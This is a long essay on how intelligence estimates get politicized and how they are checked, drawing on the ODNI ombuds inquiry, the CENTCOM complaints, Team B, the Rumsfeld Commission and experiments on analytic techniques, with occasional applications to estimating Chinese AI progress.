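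The dispute over the opening is hard to judge from outside. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain gaps in their knowledge, but a superior can deliberately weaken a warning by adding true caveats.

Analysts had similar complaints about an NIC assessment in August. They said the council's leaders had watered down the assessment's conclusions over a long review, playing up the threat from China and making the threat from Russia sound "not too controversial." John Ratcliffe, by then the DNI, insisted on including material about China although he knew analysts disagreed. He told Zulauf he knew from the intelligence he had seen that his conclusions were right. Zulauf accepted that a DNI may form his own judgment if the intelligence supports it, but said he must distinguish that judgment from the agencies' agreed view when he speaks publicly.

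#### Why China analysts held back

Zulauf also criticized the analysts who worked on China. He said they seemed hesitant to call Chinese activity interference, and reluctant to have their work brought forward, because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies. He summed up their attitude as "I don't want our intelligence used to support those policies", and said this would violate the standard of political independence.

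Two National Intelligence Officers wrote a memo in October 2020 that took a different view of what China might be doing. CIA managers pressed NIC officers to withdraw their support for the memo. Some of those officers were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. The ODNI published the memo anyway. Zulauf concluded that "there was politicization from above and below."

The public evidence about the China analysts' motives is thinner than that about the Russia papers. Zulauf paraphrased the analysts without saying how many of them felt this way, and he kept the details for a classified briefing. He also gave a more innocent reason for some of the difference, which was that analysts of Russia and China used "influence" and "interference" differently. The NIC had written definitions for Russia in 2017 but none for China. Still, the motive he described resembles that of some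 of the CIA's Sihanoukville analysts. An analyst who fears that news of a Chinese AI breakthrough will lead to an attack on a data center would also be tempted to play down the breakthrough.

#### What the inquiry could and could not do

Zulauf did not interview Grenell, who had left the ODNI and was no longer under his authority, and he spoke to nobody outside the intelligence agencies. His report therefore contains little about what the White House asked for. No ODNI official told him that anyone had given an openly political reason for an edit. He thought most of the loss of objectivity was unintentional, as leaders looked for ways to present intelligence that the administration would accept while analysts fought back.

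Ratcliffe accepted Zulauf's recommendations, which included putting instructions for edits in writing, having Russia and China analysts spend time in each other's units, and forbidding the use of "backchannel intimidation" to suppress dissent. But the Senate got the report two months after the election and two weeks before the administration left office, so it was too late to correct what officials had read during the campaign.

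Zulauf criticized the conduct of a DNI who was still in charge, which is some evidence that an ombudsman inside the DNI's office need not be powerless. But he had advantages that another ombudsman might lack. Ratcliffe had promised in writing to support his independence, and senators were waiting for an answer.

### The complaints at Central Command

Analysts can also complain to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a department. According to The Washington Times (2017), two whistleblowers did so in 2015. They worked in the intelligence directorate of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, and alleged that intelligence leaders had falsified, delayed or suppressed reports to make the war against the Islamic State look more successful than it was.

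The inquiry took about a year and a half. Investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and read a great many drafts, finished papers and emails, according to Air University, an Air Force school that carried the Pentagon's account. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* came out on February 1, 2017. By then, the general who had commanded the headquarters during the disputed period had retired.

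The Department of Defense Inspector General did not substantiate the charge of falsification. Investigators also found no systematic or intentional distortion by senior leaders, and did not find that leaders had suppressed or delayed papers. Only a few witnesses called any assessment false, and none gave a specific example. But the International Business Times reported that about half of the 82 analysts interviewed at the command's intelligence center believed someone was distorting the intelligence. The inspector general called this perception troubling and made 29 recommendations, including better communication with analysts.

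A House Joint Task Force set up by Republican committee chairmen reached a harsher conclusion in August 2016. It found that management changes from mid-2014 had led the command to publish intelligence inconsistent with the judgments of many of its senior career analysts. The published work was too positive about the fight against the Islamic State and about American efforts to train Iraqi forces. Brad Wenstrup, a member of the task force, said in a House Intelligence Committee (2016) statement that leaders were likely to omit unfavorable reports unless analysts could confirm them with near certainty.

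The task force also had results from the ODNI's yearly survey on analytic objectivity, conducted between August and October 2015. According to HSToday, 40 percent of the Central Command analysts who responded said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The figure is alarming, but it does not show how many attempts there were, because several analysts may have been reporting the same one. It also cannot show whether a manager who rewrote a paper was distorting the evidence or honestly disagreed with the author.

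The two inquiries conflict less than their headlines suggest. If managers demand more proof for bad news than for good news, their reports will be too optimistic even if every sentence is accurate and nobody means to deceive. An investigator who looks for false statements or a deliberate plan may find neither. An AI assessment could be skewed in the same way if managers accepted one agent's word that a Chinese laboratory was ahead but required three sources to report that it was behind.

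### Inspectors general and Congress

The intelligence community has had its own inspector general since 2010. That office and the congressional committees have powers the ombuds lacks, but none of them can rewrite an estimate.

| | ODNI Analytic Ombuds | Intelligence Community Inspector General | Congressional intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Works under a deputy of the DNI | President appoints, Senate confirms | Outside the executive branch |
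| Access to evidence | Can open inquiries, but the directive grants no power to compel testimony | Legal right to see all relevant records and question employees; can issue subpoenas | Can hold hearings and issue subpoenas |
| Reports to Congress | Not required by the directive | Twice a year, through the DNI | Can publish their own findings |
| Best suited to | Disputes over analysis and tradecraft | Misconduct and retaliation | Public pressure and changes in the law |

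The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists 1,177 new contacts to the office's hotline between October 2025 and March 2026, of which 318 were complaints. Seven were submissions of an "urgent concern", a legal category for serious problems that employees want to bring to Congress. These numbers cover every kind of problem, so they cannot show how many analysts complained about politicized work.

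The inspector general's powers are also weaker in practice than in law. The office reported substantial delays in getting information from the agencies. It has no technical access to most records outside the ODNI and often has to request them from the agencies, sometimes through offices led by the people under investigation. The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, was a senior adviser to the DNI before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. His earlier job could discourage an analyst from bringing a complaint about the DNI's office, though it does not prove bias.

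Complaints about analysis are hard for an inspector general to handle. Investigators are good at establishing who deleted a paragraph and whether a manager punished someone for objecting, but they need people who know the subject to decide whether "likely" was a fair reading of the evidence. The ombuds is meant to supply that expertise, and Zulauf was able to identify breaches of particular tradecraft standards, which the Central Command investigators mostly did not do.

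Congress has the most independence from the president, and Zulauf's inquiry shows that a request from senators can give an ombudsman's work an audience. But members of Congress have their own political interests. Republicans led the inquiry into Central Command while a Democratic president was conducting the war, and a committee controlled by the president's party may be reluctant to investigate an estimate he favors.

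### Is anyone doing the job in 2026?

No public record shows whether anyone holds the post of Analytic Ombuds in late 2026 or whether the office is handling complaints. An organization chart dated May 27, 2025 (ODNI, 2025) has a box for the post but no name. A November 30, 2026 copy of the ODNI's leadership page lists the inspector general and the head of the civil liberties office but no ombuds.

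The ombudsman's post may be filled even though the name is missing. Many security agencies keep their ombuds' names secret, according to Ombuds Blog's *DHS Policy Manual Explains Role of Office of Intelligence and Analysis Ombuds* (2025), and analysts may be able to find the name on internal networks. But Zulauf signed his report for the Senate, so the ODNI has not always kept the ombudsman anonymous.

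Under Directive 203, any ombuds now in office would report to the deputy director for mission integration. Will Ruger, who held that position, went on administrative leave in June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Trent Maul, a former head of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, now holds it, and his powers were growing in October, according to Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026).

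## What did Team B do in 1976, and how was its report used?

A government can also ask outsiders to challenge its analysts. In 1976 the CIA showed outside experts the secret evidence behind its estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and let them write rival versions. The outsiders became known as Team B, and the agencies' own estimators as the A Team. The best-known Team B report described the Soviet Union as seeking nuclear superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Its conclusions reached the press within weeks. Opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow and negotiating arms limits, made the same case in public for years afterwards.

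### The charge of underestimation

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter published articles comparing the Pentagon's past forecasts of Soviet missiles with what the Soviet Union later built. He accused the government of underestimating the build-up year after year.

Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* gives figures from the secret estimates that support the charge. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually made the highest forecast, had expected only 600 to 900. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted just enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had the same aim and was already deploying more than 1,000.

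A few years earlier the agencies had made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet missile forces. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, they warned that it might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. One participant in the 1976 exercise, whose name censors removed from the minutes, thought that the errors came in cycles, with periods of underestimation following periods of overestimation.

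### Colby refuses and Bush agrees

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens outside the agencies, took up the complaint. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), the board's members met President Gerald Ford on August 8, 1975. The physicist John Foster told Ford that the previous year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces had made readers complacent by presenting one point of view based on very few facts. He wanted estimates to separate facts from judgments and show the range of uncertainty. He also said that two teams should independently analyze the evidence on important questions.

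Those requests were sensible, and Directive 203 now requires analysts to meet the first two. But Foster also had a complaint unrelated to accuracy. Congress was deciding the defense budget, and Foster said that when the estimate contradicted the defense secretary's testimony, "it's like shooting ourselves in the foot."

Ford and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were less enthusiastic. Kissinger had told Ford that morning that the board was overdoing its criticism a bit but that the estimates could be improved, according to a note in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. At the meeting he warned that a demand for two views would become a ritual, and he doubted that outsiders knew enough to make the judgments. Ford doubted that the agencies could compete with themselves, but asked the board to draft a directive. At this stage the pressure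 was coming from the board, although Joshua Rovner blames the Ford administration for Team B.

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, resisted. With the unanimous support of the agency heads, he proposed that the board read the 1975 estimate before deciding what it wanted. He wrote to its chairman on December 2 that the board's criticisms had been "sweeping" and that he worried Ford might get a false impression of the estimates. CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975) contains his letter and notes for a presentation to the board two days later. The briefers planned to say that their main judgments had changed little but that the new estimate conveyed a more pessimistic outlook than the last one. The analysts had therefore begun to sound more worried before Team B existed.

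The board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too, and in April 1976 it renewed its proposal. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. One of Bush's deputies, George Carver, drafted the rules for the experiment and suggested that the board's chairman, Leo Cherne, or another board member sign them. When Carver asked for permission to send the draft, Bush wrote on the note, "Let her fly!! OK."

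### Three panels and one point of view

Team B consisted of three panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, another defenses against low-flying bombers, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The third panel wrote the report that people usually mean by "Team B."

Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* set out twelve rules. Each panel would see all the evidence the A Team saw on its subject, work separately, and finish its draft at the same time. The two sides would then question each other, without trying to compromise, and could revise their drafts. Selected readers would receive the official estimate together with a volume containing the panels' reports, the A Team's analysis of the same subjects, and each side's comments on the other. A group of senior officials would review the experiment afterwards.

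The rules required panelists to be experts who were not working on the estimate, but did not require a range of opinions. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. Its other members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the government's arms control agency. The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organizers had "deliberately selected" people known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their job was to find out whether the evidence could support a good case for that view.

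The minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that on August 18 the panel agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief." The members also agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. They settled on this main criticism before they began their review, and their library of documents would not be complete for another five days. Some members, however, already knew the estimates well from government service.

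They had twelve weeks at most, and they conceded in the report that haste had left flaws in it.

### From Soviet intentions to Soviet weapons

Pipes and his colleagues started from a real weakness in American intelligence. Satellites and listening posts could count missiles but could not show why the Soviet Union was building them. The panel argued that analysts who avoided this question unknowingly answered it by assuming that Soviet leaders wanted what American leaders would want, an error it called "mirror-imaging." It thought that Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they assumed the Soviet government built missiles only to prevent a war.

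The panel wanted to begin with Russian history, Soviet military writings and speeches to party members. It argued that leaders of a dictatorship had to mean what they told their own officials, because the officials treated these statements as orders. From these sources it concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in order to do so. The panel then used this conclusion to interpret weapons whose purpose was ambiguous.

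Analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States and return. Team B listed the evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use it closer to home, against NATO and China. The Soviet air force had few tanker aircraft, rarely practiced refueling the Backfire, flew it on fairly short missions and did not stage it from Arctic bases. But the bomber had a refueling probe, and with two refuelings it could fly between continents. Team B thought the Soviet Union had probably designed it for both purposes. It added that the number of Backfires it expected would be excessive for nearby targets alone, and so used its own forecast as evidence of the bomber's purpose.

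The SS-20, a mobile missile, raised a similar question. It could reach Europe and Asia but not most of the United States. It shared its first two stages with the SS-16, an intercontinental missile, so engineers could in principle add a third stage to give it intercontinental range. No agency disputed that this was feasible, and the panel was right that the official estimate should have discussed it. But the panel went further and predicted that Soviet leaders would conceal how many parts they made to keep the option open.

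### A detection system that nobody had seen

The panel's reasoning was weakest on submarines. American missile submarines could hide in the ocean and strike back after a Soviet attack, so a Soviet method of finding them would have upset the nuclear balance. The Soviet navy was behind in tracking submarines by sound and was spending heavily on other methods, such as magnetic sensors and the study of underwater wakes. The official 1975 estimate was that the navy had little chance of succeeding within ten years.

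Team B noted that the Soviet Union had apparently deployed none of these systems and wrote that, given how much it was spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." The obvious explanation was that the research had not worked, but the panel suggested that the Soviet navy might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" that American intelligence had missed.

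A failed search cannot make a hidden system more likely. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system exists, and that American intelligence would miss it half the time if it did. After a search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11 percent:

(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.11

If Soviet secrecy were so good that American intelligence would always miss the system, the failed search would leave the chance at 20 percent. Heavy spending on research might justify a higher starting figure, but the evidence would then be the spending. The failed search could still only lower the chance or leave it unchanged.

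The panel's more modest conclusions were reasonable. It said that the Navy was withholding much of the relevant evidence, that neutral scientists should review that evidence, and that nobody could yet forecast Soviet success or failure with confidence. It also suspected that analysts had taken such a firm position partly to protect the American submarine program, but offered no direct evidence.

Panel members sometimes disagreed about what missing evidence meant. On September 8 they discussed whether the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could fly on low, fast paths and arrive with little warning. Wolfowitz said that Soviet leaders liked to conceal important capabilities. According to the CIA minutes, Jasper Welch, an Air Force general advising the panel, replied that they had little to gain from concealing this one, and Graham thought that American intelligence would probably detect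 the tests. Nobody seems to have raised similar doubts about the submarine detector.

### How the forecasts turned out

Garthoff compared the report with what historians and analysts later learned. He was not a neutral judge, because he had been an intelligence analyst and had helped negotiate the first agreement limiting Soviet and American missiles, which the panel's members disliked. But most of his comparisons concern things that people could eventually count.

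| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened, according to Garthoff |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile missile | The program would continue apace | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Conversion of SS-20s to intercontinental range | The Soviet Union would keep the option open | It converted none |
| Accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | Better than the agencies thought | Team B's figures were too high |
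| New methods of finding submarines | Possibly already in service | The threat never appeared |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would impose no limit in the foreseeable future | Leaders had just slowed spending and did not speed it up again for nine years |
| The balance of power | Soviet leaders might expect superiority within ten years | Within ten years a weakening Soviet Union was urging radical disarmament |

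All these errors made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was. An unbiased forecaster working from poor evidence would also make many errors, but some would understate the danger.

Roland Herbst, the spokesman for one of Team B's technical panels, told a joint meeting on September 9 that a missile's accuracy depended on the quality of its guidance system and that no data existed on the systems in the SS-18 and SS-19. His panel nevertheless believed that Soviet instruments were better than the estimate allowed. Accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos, and Garthoff says the error about accuracy fed years of unwarranted fear about a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviet Union might be tempted to strike first.

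The dispute about the economy began in May 1976, when the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, partly because a source had seen the actual budget for 1970. The CIA did not change its count of Soviet weapons. Team B treated the higher figure as proof that the military came first and that civilian needs would not hold it back. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, told Ford instead that the agencies had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that the correction made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces. On Rumsfeld's reading, the Soviet Union was paying twice as much for the same weapons, which should have made it harder to keep building them. Team B was right that Soviet leaders would sacrifice living standards for arms, but wrong to infer that they could do so without limit.

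The agencies' own record in these years was mixed. They had been badly wrong about missile numbers in the 1960s and about spending until 1976. But they were right about submarine detection, and the CIA was right that the Backfire bomber would be used mainly near the Soviet Union. Garthoff thinks the official estimates of the mid-1970s and later generally overstated the Soviet threat. If so, Team B was correcting an underestimation that had mostly ended. Team B conceded in its report that the estimates of the previous two years had been more realistic.

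### Where Team B was right

The staff that helped the Director of Central Intelligence oversee all the agencies reviewed the agencies' estimates since 1960 to see whether the criticism was fair. Its February 1977 draft, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), said the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented", and that the panel offered few authoritative references even when it had found real weaknesses in the estimates. But the draft called the panel's central theme "close to the mark", saying the agencies had put too little effort into understanding what motivated Soviet military policy, partly because officials kept asking for hard facts and showed little interest in anything else.

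The reviewers upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. They believed that Soviet leaders had entertained the idea under Khrushchev that the ability to destroy the enemy's society was enough, but had dropped it by the mid-1960s, and that American analysts had missed the change despite having writings that revealed it. The reviewers also agreed that analysts had compared Soviet and American strength without showing how they reached their conclusions. In several recent estimates, only about half of these comparisons had reasonable support.

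The CIA reviewers rejected other parts of the panel's case. They found that analysts had openly considered the differences between Soviet and American approaches to submarine detection and had reached their conclusions by analysis. They also found it hard to accept that estimators had played down the build-up to help arms negotiations.

The panel's best evidence for that last charge concerned missile defenses. In 1967 estimators wrote that the high cost of these defenses would force Soviet leaders to make difficult choices. The point faded from later estimates as American policy on missile defense changed. After a 1972 treaty limited the defenses, nobody asked whether the Soviet Union would spend the savings on other weapons. The panel called this a strong circumstantial case of political influence, but conceded that analysts might have overlooked the issue. The reviewers attributed the low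 missile forecasts of the 1960s to mistaken analysis, but neither side could prove its explanation.

Garthoff found that Team B had little direct effect. The official 1976 estimate became more cautious in places and the military agencies hardened their dissents, but he attributes later changes in the forecasts to new evidence rather than to the panel's arguments. Modern defenders claim a larger effect. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, an introduction to excerpts republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, credits the panel with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat.

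Pipes defended the report for decades. In 2003 he told the journalist Sam Tanenhaus that his panel had dealt with only one problem, the Soviet strategy for nuclear weapons, and that archives opened since the Cold War had proved it right. The archives did show that Soviet commanders planned to use nuclear weapons if war broke out in Europe. But NATO had such plans too, and these plans are not evidence that Soviet leaders expected to win a general nuclear war. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that the leaders ever believed they could count on winning one, though he admits that nobody can fully settle the question. Pipes's defense also leaves out the report's many claims about particular weapons.

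Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. Anne Cahn, an arms control scholar, is at least as harsh. Her book *Killing Detente* (1998) describes the exercise as an attack by the political right on the CIA and on détente, and an earlier article of hers linked it to a trillion-dollar military build-up in the 1980s. The evidence supports their view of the forecasts, but it gives less support to dismissing all of the panel's criticism, because the CIA director's own staff, who had no reason to flatter Team B, accepted a good part of it.

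### The leak and the campaign against détente

On December 2, 1976, Pipes's panel discussed how to get its report to a wider audience after the CIA had refused to declassify it. Pipes wanted to ask the advisory board for help, and also suggested a Freedom of Information Act request or unclassified articles on the same subject. According to the CIA minutes, Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the panel.

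On December 26, *The New York Times* published an account of the exercise, including a claim that the panel had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees." The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that this claim was untrue. Details had leaked several times, against Bush's and Cherne's orders, and had appeared in garbled and one-sided form. The committee never learned who was responsible. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, objected that the committee had still implied, without evidence, that the panel's side was responsible for the leaks.

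The leaks came at a useful moment for opponents of détente, because Jimmy Carter had just won the presidency and wanted a new arms agreement. Nitze, Pipes and others had formed the Committee on the Present Danger, which warned of a Soviet drive for superiority and campaigned against the arms treaty that Carter signed in 1979. Ronald Reagan joined the committee, won the presidency in 1980 and hired Pipes as an adviser on the Soviet Union.

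Gary Hart, a Democratic senator, thought this had been the purpose from the start. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He cited letters in which the advisory board called past estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought the panel was right. He noted with satisfaction that in about a year its view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy."

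It is hard to say how much of that change the panel caused. The Soviet Union was deploying new missiles, and many people who never saw the report drew their own conclusions. Carter asked the Senate to set his treaty aside only after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Team B added the suggestion that the secret evidence, which the public could not check, supported the case against détente.

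### An argument for one side

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence evaluated the procedure and did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop protested that nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. The committee approved of asking outsiders to criticize estimates, and found that the technical panels had contributed constructively through give-and-take. But it found that the membership of the panel on objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the panel had spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one. It also found that the CIA had supervised this panel loosely and sent fairly junior analysts to debate its famous and articulate members.

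Moynihan saw nothing wrong with choosing critics for Team B. If someone had set up a Team B in 1962, he argued, it should have consisted of people who had doubted the exaggerated missile forecasts of the 1950s. That is a good defense of an adversarial panel, but an adversarial process should hear both sides, and nobody asked a team of optimists to build the strongest case that the Soviet Union was weaker or more cautious than the agencies believed. The A Team could not make that case because it included military analysts, some of whom were as alarmed as Pipes, and because it had to produce a judgment that all the agencies could discuss, rather than an argument. Garthoff wrote that the government had needed an imaginative "Team C" that could foresee a declining Soviet Union.

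Wallop wanted several competing teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence, while the committee preferred panels with a broad range of members. Either arrangement would have made it harder to present one group's case as the hidden truth about Soviet power.

Cherne's rules offered some protection by giving the same readers the panel's report, the official analysis and both sides' comments. The leak removed that protection because the report itself stayed classified until the 1990s. Newspaper readers in 1976 learned that experts with access to secrets had reached a grim conclusion, but could not examine the reasoning. They could not see that the panel had listed good reasons to think the Backfire was meant for targets in Europe and China, or that its warning about submarines depended on a system for which the panel had no evidence.

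## Do second teams and written standards make estimates better?

Team B was independent of the agencies and still got most of its forecasts wrong. A president who demands an alarming estimate may also get one that turns out to be correct, because the rival was that strong. Researchers therefore need separate tests for accuracy and independence. They can check accuracy against later events, but to check independence they have to find out why analysts wrote what they did.

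### The Rumsfeld Commission

In November 1995 the agencies estimated that no country other than the major nuclear powers would, within fifteen years, have a missile able to reach Canada or the 48 mainland states. The physicist Richard Garwin (1998) recalls in *What we did* that some members of Congress were unhappy, in many cases because the estimate gave them no reason to build a national missile defense right away. Congress set up a commission to reassess the threat. Its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, had been defense secretary at the time of Team B.

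Republican leaders nominated six of the nine members and Democratic leaders nominated three. The members included Paul Wolfowitz, a former adviser to Team B, and Garwin, who opposed the planned missile defense. The agencies gave the members hundreds of briefings and access to secret documents. The rules allowed dissenting footnotes, but nobody wrote one, and Rumsfeld had every member agree to every word of the report.

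The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States concluded in its *Executive Summary* (1998) that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to hit the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. It thought Iraq would need ten years, and that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

Garwin thought the commission's finding differed less from the 1995 estimate than it seemed to. The agencies had predicted what countries would do, while the commission described what they could do with enough money, priority and foreign help. The commission also counted Alaska and Hawaii, which are closer to North Korea than the mainland is. But it did correct the agencies' mistaken expectation that a country would visibly test a missile for years before deploying it, as in the early American and Soviet programs. North Korea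 had apparently tested its No Dong missile only once before deploying and selling it. Analysts could make the same mistake about an AI laboratory that can skip some experiments by learning from its rivals' published methods.

Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, was much more critical of the Rumsfeld Commission. His *Rumsfeld Reprise* argues that it often ignored the considered views of intelligence professionals and favored very unlikely worst cases. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* makes the opposite charge, that the Clinton administration framed the question for the 1995 estimate to get a reassuring answer.

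A speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat* said that events had proved the commission right almost as soon as it reported, and cited the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, but those took place in May 1998, two months before the report. North Korea's launch of a three-stage rocket over Japan that August was better evidence. However, when the fifteen years ended in 2010, North Korea, Iran and Iraq all still lacked a working intercontinental missile, and North Korea first tested one successfully in 2017. The commission's own forecast is almost impossible to score because its five years start with a secret decision that outsiders cannot date.

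The agencies changed their approach in their next major missile estimate, in 1999, describing what countries could do as well as what they probably would do. Supporters of missile defense also used the commission's report to argue for rapid deployment. Garwin protested that the commission had never considered whether a missile defense system would work, and he thought simple decoys would defeat it.

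### A second opinion on bin Laden's hiding place

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts believed that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had followed a courier there, but nobody had identified bin Laden. The CIA had some of its own people argue against the theory. In late April Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, also gave the intelligence to a few analysts who had not worked on the case. These analysts had only days to review it, because President Obama was about to decide on a raid.

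The CIA's lead analyst put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at about 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 percent and told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. The most doubtful of Leiter's reviewers said about 40 percent, although the group found no better explanation for the compound. Obama later said he had treated the odds as fifty-fifty. He approved the raid, and American commandos found and killed bin Laden.

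The result does not prove that the lead analyst had judged the evidence best, since something with a 40 percent chance happens two times in five. The reviewers did not change the decision, but they helped show Obama how much informed people disagreed. Even the lowest estimate made this a far better lead than any in years. If he had been deciding whether to bomb a foreign data center and risk war, his decision might have depended on whether the chance was 40 or 95 percent.

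### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel has a permanent version of this kind of review. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, largely because Israeli military intelligence analysts were sure that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons. Afterwards, military intelligence created a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. Its officers come from the same organization as the analysts they challenge and can see the same secret material. The head of the unit reports directly to the chief of military intelligence, so the managers whose work the unit criticizes cannot block its papers.

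The unit still existed in October 2023, when Israel was again surprised, this time by a Hamas attack from Gaza. Israel's leaders had believed that Hamas did not want a war. This serious failure does not show that the unit is useless, because nobody knows how many smaller mistakes it has prevented. Another weakness of a permanent devil's advocate is that colleagues know its job is to disagree, so they can read its papers without wondering whether they themselves are wrong.

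### When a challenge is likely to help

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues at Berkeley found that groups came up with more and better ideas when one member sincerely held a minority view than when someone acted as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate sometimes led the others to think of new arguments for what they already believed. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement was also better at getting groups to look for evidence against their first choice. These were short exercises with no secrets or careers at stake, but they suggest that an agency should look for an analyst who actually doubts an estimate before it assigns a devil's advocate.

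The members of Team B were sincere too, so a second team needs more than sincerity. Leiter's reviewers had an advantage over Team B because they had no public position to defend. They also answered the same question as the first team and gave probabilities, so Obama could see exactly how far apart the two teams' estimates were. The Rumsfeld Commission answered a somewhat different question from the agencies, which made their disagreement look larger than it was. The commission was most useful when it named one assumption, about the length of testing, and produced evidence against it.

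A second team can help only if it finishes before the leader has committed himself, and if someone has to answer its objections. For an estimate of Chinese AI, that would mean giving doubters the raw reports while analysts were still drafting, then sending the president both sets of probabilities and the reasons they differ.

### Testing a technique for weighing hypotheses

Agencies also train analysts to question their own conclusions. One of the best-known methods is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell she rates how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, for example from −2 to 2. She adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks first.

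*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that ranking hypotheses only by their negative ratings can give strange results. If one hypothesis is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and another is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the second wins because its negative total is smaller, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly fit the first.

The researchers tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, split at random into two equal groups. One group had just learned the method and had to use it, while the other learned it only after the experiment. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to, given the size of each tribe, how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the prisoner had. The researchers used Bayes' theorem, treating the traits as independent, to calculate the correct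 probabilities for the four tribes, which were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

| Measure | Group using the method | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100 percent | 177 percent | 154 percent |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average. The method did not improve accuracy in the experiment, but the difference in error between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the result does not show that the method does harm. The trained analysts were much better at recognizing which evidence was useful, but they did not turn that knowledge into better answers.

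Simple arithmetic helped more. If an analyst gave probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120, the researchers took 5 points off each. Such corrections reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and most of that gain came from the first two or three people. Averaging random answers also reduced their error, so part of the improvement came only from canceling out extremes. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers could not do.

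The task was artificial. The analysts had all the evidence in front of them and were told to assume the prisoner was truthful, whereas much of the work on a secret AI project is deciding whether to believe the source. The comparison was also imperfect. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80 percent of the comparison group drew a similar table without being asked.

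The same article describes a study of 191 law students in which the method did not change how likely they thought it was that a suspect was guilty. In a new experiment with 161 university students and staff, Dhami and colleagues found that Heuer's table did not stop people from relying only on supporting evidence. Putting the hypotheses in rows instead of columns did help. They also tested 62 Dutch military analysts, most of whom did not show this bias to begin with. Perhaps the bias that the method was designed to correct is less common than Heuer thought. But none of these analysts had spent years defending one of the hypotheses, as some analysts working on Iraq had.

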